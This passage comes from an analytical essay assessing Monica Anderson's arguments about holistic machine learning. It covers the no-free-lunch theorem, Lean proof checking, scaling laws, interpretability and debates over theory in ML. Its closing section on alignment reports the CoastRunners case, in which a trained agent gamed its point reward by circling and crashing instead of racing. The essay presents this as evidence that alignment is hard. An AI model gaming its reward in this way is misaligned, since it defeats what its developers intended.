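- They chose whole words as the unit of text, so "riverbank" has no connection to "bank".
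- They chose a window of five words. In "The bank, which the family had owned since the old mill closed, flooded", the most useful word lies outside it.
- They chose to multiply, and the example shows that this choice can decide the answer.
- They decided that there were two meanings and sorted the 200 sentences between them. A blood bank will end up in one pile or the other.
- They assumed that both meanings are equally common. If the business is four times as common, its score rises to 0.0096 and it wins after all.

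Anderson made similar decisions for her own program. It reads characters, while most language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It compares things by Jaccard distance, which depends on how much two sets overlap. If two sets contain five distinct items between them and share two, their similarity is 2/5 and their distance is 3/5. The program learns by "neural Darwinism", a kind of selection among connections.

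Flyxion strengthens Anderson's case against hand-written models by arguing that once the designer has discarded a feature, reasoning inside the model cannot reveal that it mattered. The three rules ignore "rod" entirely, and the counting program ignores word order and anything six words away, so neither can reveal that these features matter. Learning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### No free lunch

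These choices illustrate an objection that applies to learning in general. Examples alone never determine what to expect in a new case, so every learner needs some prior assumption. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a version of this in 1996. His result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, is that all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen when averaged over every way the world could be.

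Suppose a learner must predict a yes-or-no answer from three yes-or-no clues. The clues can combine in eight ways, and the learner has seen the right answer for six of them. The other two answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, and all four possibilities fit what it has seen. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both answers right in one of these cases, one right in two and none right in the last. On average across the four cases, it gets one of the two right, the same as tossing a coin.

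So a method with no assumptions would be useless. Anderson seems to accept something like this, since she approvingly quotes MIT researcher Patrick Winston's remark that people can learn only what they already almost know.

Her best reply is that general assumptions are much weaker than a theory of the subject. The theorem includes worlds in which the words near "bank" have nothing to do with its meaning, but nobody needs a program that works in those worlds. The counting program relies on nearby words being informative, which is true in many languages. In Swedish, for example, "val" can mean a whale or an election. The counting program needs only new sentences sorted by meaning to handle this word, while the three rules about loans and mud don't help, so someone would have to write new ones.

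Methods that assume less need more data. The written rules needed no examples, the counting program needed 200, and large language models train on trillions of words. Anderson's distinction still holds, but as a matter of degree. Designers can build in less knowledge of the subject and let the machine learn more of it, as long as they have enough examples.

### Deep learning as artificial intuition

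Deep learning made this trade on a huge scale. Falchi dates its revival to 2012, when a deep network built by Geoffrey Hinton's team won a contest in recognizing objects in photographs. He compares such a network to a small child who can say "doggie" without knowing how, and calls this "a form of artificial intuition".

In KDnuggets, Perez reaches the same conclusion and connects it to Anderson. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, logical thinking. Perez argues that classical AI imitated the logical kind, and that researchers then "luckily stumbled upon" the intuitive kind in deep learning.

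This counts in Anderson's favour, because she had been arguing for learned recognition on her website since 2007. But deep learning can't fairly be called her prediction, since neural-network researchers, including Hinton, had defended learning from examples for decades. Her program also differs from standard deep learning in that it doesn't use backpropagation, a procedure that measures the error in a network's output and uses calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to it.

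Perez also had doubts about backpropagation. Perez prefers systems whose overall behaviour emerges from interactions between parts that act only on local information, and so would rather say "localized models" than "model-free". The term is more accurate, because the parts do contain models, though very small ones. But backpropagation adjusts each connection using an error computed from the whole network's output. Deep learning, the only artificial intuition that Perez thought worked very well, therefore didn't meet Perez's own standard. Perez expected later, more modular systems to rely less on this network-wide error, but today's large language models are still trained by backpropagation.

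Perez also thought in 2017 that researchers did not understand predictive learning well, and suspected that they might find the missing pieces by accident. Within a few years, training programs to predict the next word turned out to be enough for them to converse, translate and write code.

### Logic as a checker

Anderson concluded early on that logic cannot be the basis of intelligence. Mathematics is the obvious place to test this, and learned systems have become very good at it. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem about primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians then checked it. The article also says that developers train the newer models partly by trial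 and error, the first method on Perez's list.

Computers increasingly do the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs, and a small program at its core tests whether each step follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. If one step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

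This fits Anderson's view of where ideas come from, since logic engines had been available for decades but it took learned systems to find these proofs. It also shows that she gave up the seven demands too quickly. The search for a proof can be opaque and different on every run, but anyone who runs Lean on the finished file gets the same result and can inspect every step. Logic can also help during training, when developers can use a checker to mark the model's attempts.

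Her position allows for this. Flyxion quotes her formula "Intelligence = Understanding + Reasoning" and reports that she puts understanding first because nobody can reason about what they don't understand. On that reading, logic is a useful second stage, which is a much milder claim than saying that intelligent beings can mostly do without it.

Mathematics is a favourable case for logic, though, because its definitions and axioms already form an exact model. No checker can certify that a woman with a rod was waiting by a river. Even in mathematics, someone has to translate the original question into Lean's language, and Lean will accept a correct proof of a mistranslated statement. Judging whether the formal statement matches the original question takes an understanding of the subject that the checker doesn't have.

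## The later argument: machine learning as something other than science (the 2020s)

In her later essays, Anderson argues that science cannot explain the step of turning a messy question into an exact one. *Experimental Epistemology* sets out this argument and includes an excerpt from "The Red Pill of Machine Learning", which she considers her most important essay. She argues that choosing a model requires epistemic reduction, the discarding of whatever is irrelevant. Science "has no equations" for this step, or for learning, understanding, reasoning or abstraction, because it depends on all of them. Anderson therefore says that AI researchers who want machines to perform the step have to look for the answer in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, rather than in science.

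This is what she means by "Machine Learning is not Scientific". By August 2024 Anderson had extended the slogan to intelligence in general, giving her essay "AI Laughs At NP-Hardness" the subtitle "Intelligence is fortunately not Scientific". She opens "Beyond Science" (May 2025) by saying that the difference between reductionism and holism has been her main message since 2005 and has now become "critical knowledge".

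### From a flowerpot to an equation

Suppose a flowerpot falls from a balcony 12 metres above the street, and an insurer wants to know whether a passer-by had time to get out of the way. The situation includes a geranium, a wet railing, a cat, some wind and a tenant who is behind on the rent. A physicist might reduce it like this:

1. Replace "time to get out of the way" with the number of seconds between the pot leaving the railing and hitting the pavement. The rent drops out here.
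2. Treat the pot, the soil and the geranium as a single point, which removes their shape and any spin.
3. Keep gravity, treat it as equally strong all the way down, and ignore the air.
4. Assume that the pot started from rest.

That leaves a point that gains speed at a steady rate g. After t seconds its speed is gt, so its average speed is gt/2 and it has fallen gt²/2. Setting this equal to the height h and solving for t gives the formula for the falling stone, t = √(2h/g), or about 1.6 seconds here.

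We can check some of these steps with physics. For a pot that weighs three kilograms and is 20 centimetres across, air resistance adds less than two hundredths of a second to the fall, so ignoring it was safe. The last assumption is riskier, because a knock from the cat could change the time by more than ten times as much as air resistance does. The fall took about 1.8 seconds if the cat knocked the pot upwards at two metres per second, and about 1.4 seconds if it knocked the pot downwards at that speed.

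So science does have equations for what it costs to leave something out, provided somebody thinks of it. Statisticians also have formulas for choosing between models. A well-known one, which Hirotugu Akaike published in the 1970s, is

score = 2k − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of adjustable values in the model and L is the probability the model gives to the observed data. The lowest score wins, so an extra adjustable value has to earn its place by improving the fit. But Akaike's formula only ranks models that somebody has already written down, and it would never have put the cat on the list. Anderson is right that this takes experience, in this case mostly of cats.

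It doesn't follow that the answer lies outside science. Scientists needed vision and memory before they could measure anything, yet they study both. Anderson's own introduction to *Experimental Epistemology* quotes the philosopher James Beebe, who calls the experimental part of such work primarily a scientific activity. She then proposes to test theories of knowledge by building them into software, and says it is already possible to measure their effects on a system's competence. One of her hints for designers is that detecting something new requires recognizing "everything old". A programmer could test this by removing ordinary words from a program's vocabulary and counting how many it then wrongly flags as new. Most people would call that science even if it produces no equation, and Darwin's theory of natural selection also started without equations.

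*Some limitations of reductionism about epistemology* makes a milder case that doesn't require leaving science. It calls breaking things into pieces an excellent strategy for most of human knowledge, but argues that the strategy has often misled people who study how to think. It also complains that philosophers tend to treat knowledge as a matter of sentences, as Cyc's designers did.

### Equations for learning

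Learning is on Anderson's list of things without equations, but psychologists have had one since 1972, when Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula for how animals learn that one event signals another. A simplified version is

change in expectation = k × (outcome − expectation)

Suppose a dog hears a bell before each meal, k is 0.3 and a meal counts as 1. The dog's expectation of food rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66, in ever smaller steps. The full theory adds up the expectations from every signal present. This explains why a dog that already expects food from the bell learns almost nothing about a light that the experimenter adds later. The bell has already led the dog to expect the meal, so the meal is no longer a surprise.

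Language models have equations as well. Researchers call them scaling laws, and they predict a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that would remain if N and D were unlimited, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

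DeepMind already had a large model called Gopher. The formula implied that roughly the same amount of computing would be better used to train a much smaller model on much more text, so the team built one and called it Chinchilla.

| Model | Size (N) | Training tokens (D) | Error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

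Chinchilla beat Gopher on most of the tests the team tried. Other researchers later found mistakes in the fit and corrected the constants, but Chinchilla still ranks first under the corrected formula.

This is a successful quantitative prediction about learning, so "no equations" is false as a general statement. But it predicts only how much error remains. Nobody can tell from L what a model has learned, such as whether it will be able to add two numbers or understand a joke.

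Hoffmann's team also performed an epistemic reduction. Their formula includes the size of the network and the quantity of text, but leaves out the text's subject matter and nearly everything about the network's design. Such a formula is reliable only while the things it leaves out stay much the same.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

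Scaling laws describe the diminishing gains developers get from scaling up one method. In Hoffmann's formula, doubling Chinchilla's training text lowers the error by 0.029, and doubling it again lowers it by only 0.024. Better methods change the constants in the formula. But researchers didn't learn which methods to try from any scaling law, so Anderson's "no equations" still holds on that point.

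### Organic Learning

Anderson has also implemented her theory in a software system she calls Organic Learning, which has learned the syntax of a language from text alone. She says the program reads characters and builds a network of discrete "pseudo-neurons", each of which a given text either reaches or doesn't.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the old idea of an on-off neuron to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed that a network of "all-or-none" neurons could do simple calculations with true and false statements.

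On-off neurons are hard to train with gradient descent, the standard method, which nudges each connection in whichever direction reduces the error. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 1, and its two active connections contribute 0.4 and 0.5. The neuron doesn't fire. Raising the first connection to 0.45 changes nothing, so there is no slope to follow, but raising it to 0.5 makes the neuron fire. Selection among connections avoids this problem because, like a genetic algorithm, it uses only the result of each trial, though it may try many useless variants first.

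Anderson reports that in under five minutes on a Mac laptop, the program learns enough English syntax to score 100% on her classification test. It doesn't need graphics processors, the chips developers usually use to train neural networks. Once trained, it can process almost a million characters per second.

In the test, the program classifies text that was not in its training material. Anderson calls the test "simple but fair", and the items aren't meant to trick the program. The score therefore shows that the program quickly learns regularities in the form of English, but not that it knows what a sentence means. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same syntax but different meanings.

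A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. A program that gets 50 out of 50 items right could easily have a true error rate of 5%. And simple programs can do very well using only the form of a text. In 1994, William Cavnar and John Trenkle identified the language of newsgroup messages with 99.8% accuracy by counting short strings of characters. Anderson's result would be more informative if it were reported with the score of a simple program like theirs on the same items.

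When she wrote this description, in about 2024, she acknowledged that the demonstration handled classification, "not dialog". She was adding the kind of next-token prediction that GPT models use, but had no publishable results from it. She also estimated that her syntax learning takes about a millionth of the time and energy of training a GPT model, but conceded that this isn't a fair comparison, because a GPT model learns facts, programming and several languages along with its syntax.

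A more serious gap is that Anderson's Connectome Algorithms, which she uses to find abstractions and synonyms in the network, were "not quite working yet". Abstraction is close to what she means by epistemic reduction, since both involve dropping details that don't matter. The published results therefore cover the easier part of her programme and omit the step she says AI research should focus on.

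Her choice of method is reasonable, though. In *The Architecture of a Biologically Plausible Language Organ*, Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2023) describe a network of stylized neurons that learned nouns, verbs and their meanings from a modest number of sentences without backpropagation. It instead used Hebbian learning, in which a connection gets stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Their system learned from sentences paired with simulated perceptions, so it could connect words with things, whereas Anderson's learns syntax from text alone. Later work of the same kind also covered word order and produced new sentences. These systems are still far from holding a conversation, but they make it plausible that a network can begin to learn a language without backpropagation.

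### Taking networks apart

Anderson opens "LLMs Are Not", a post from April 2025, by denying that large language models are models. She writes that models are "human-understandable" simplifications of reality. This raises the question of whether people can understand a trained network by taking it apart, as a reductionist would.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to do that. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* describes their approach as "bottom-up" because they start with a model's components and look for the properties that emerge from them. Antikythera's *Learning* explains that in image-recognition networks, higher-level features arise as combinations of lower-level ones, so a banana detector can be built from simpler visual features. It also says that a real explanation of why this works requires more insight into the successive layers.

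Language models are harder to interpret, but in 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made progress by examining how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model, then traced which features influenced which. Between "Dallas" and "Austin" they found features that stood for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model took two steps and hadn't just memorized the answer.

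*The follies of holism* objects that people who refuse to analyse a system's parts miss information about it. The Dallas experiment is a good example, because someone who saw only the answer "Austin" couldn't tell the two explanations apart. But Lindsey's team said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The readable network was also a simplified stand-in, so they too had to decide what to leave out.

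Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried making the network itself simpler by training small language models in which nearly all the connection weights were zero. For some simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, they could isolate a small circuit, remove the rest of the network and still get the right answer. But such a model is less capable than an ordinary one of the same size.

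These results count against the idea that reductionist methods stop working once a machine has learned something complicated. They don't challenge Anderson's advice about how to build one, because nobody at Anthropic wrote a rule linking Dallas to Texas. She could also point out that the readable explanations are partial and Gao's cleaner circuits came from weaker models.

Some philosophers would object to her definition. Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that they are, because these systems can capture what is and isn't possible in a natural language. They don't think a model has to be simple enough to follow. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant (2025) doubts that language models represent the structure of language. Ruyant thinks they represent a class of appropriate utterances, which the models' makers construct. If so,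 people considerably influenced what the machine learned, even though they wrote no grammar.

### Does machine learning do without theory?

Philosophers of science have argued about this at length, but mostly in response to Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, who is the "Anderson 2008" cited in their papers. His essay "The End of Theory" claimed that enough data would make the scientific method obsolete. Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, takes the essay as a typical expression of the view that machines will take over the human role in science. Monica Anderson claims instead that some problems never suited the scientific method. Objections to Chris Anderson's argument apply to hers only when they target the idea the two share, that a machine can learn a subject without being given a theory of it.

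In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that no use of machine learning in science is free of theory. Generalizing from examples always requires background assumptions, as philosophers have recognized since David Hume in the 18th century. Andrews says researchers bring in these assumptions when they formulate the problem, collect and clean the data, and design, train and evaluate the model.

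AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much theory this can involve. Its designers gave it sets of related proteins from many species, because biologists knew that parts that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. They also built some of the geometry of three-dimensional space into the network.

According to Andrews, researchers who suppress their assumptions don't get rid of them, and end up mistaking quirks of the data for discoveries. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported a similar case. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays could also tell which hospital an X-ray came from, and it often did worse on X-rays from hospitals it hadn't trained on. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognizing the hospital helped the network predict it. Someone had to know how hospitals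 work to see that this was a problem. The case resembles the earlier example of the cat on the balcony, except that here the machine did the reduction and kept the wrong information.

Monica Anderson's best defence is that Andrews uses "theory" very broadly, for any prior conception of the subject, while Anderson wants to exclude something narrower, a model of the subject that people have written in advance. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) support her in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, arguing that building a machine-learning model is "mostly indifferent to domain-theory", meaning knowledge of the field in which scientists use it, and that this affects how easily methods move from one field to another. As Florian Boge, whom Andrews criticizes, puts it, a computer simulation starts from a conception of the thing under study, while deep learning starts from a conception of the data.

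Andrews rejects any sliding scale between theory and data, because every such inference needs both. That seems too strict. AlphaFold and language models both depend on human assumptions, but AlphaFold's designers put in far more biology than a language model's designers put in linguistics, even if nobody can quantify the difference.

People also remain involved after training. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, use examples from neuroscience to show how much designers and modellers still contribute. The view that machine learning is not scientific can also lead to opposite conclusions. Boon agrees that nobody has to feed a theory or law into the learning process, but concludes that machine learning therefore can't replace science, since people learn nothing meaningful about the world from an opaque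 model. Monica Anderson starts from much the same contrast but sees machine learning as a way past the limits of science.

### Is alignment trivial?

According to Provoke.fm's summary of a 2023 interview, Anderson claims that AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, is "trivial", and that somebody has to program malevolent behaviour intentionally. The second claim fits badly with the rest of her thinking, because a machine that learns most of its behaviour from experience can learn bad behaviour too. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described a program that they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points instead of for finishing the race. Although nobody had programmed it to do so, it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. Anderson could correctly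 reply that recklessness isn't malevolence, but alignment has to deal with both, so it wouldn't be trivial even if malevolence never arose by accident. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses "trivial" more cautiously, for a world in which developers need only train away problems that they can easily detect. Its author is positive about the alignment of current models but still very worried about future ones.
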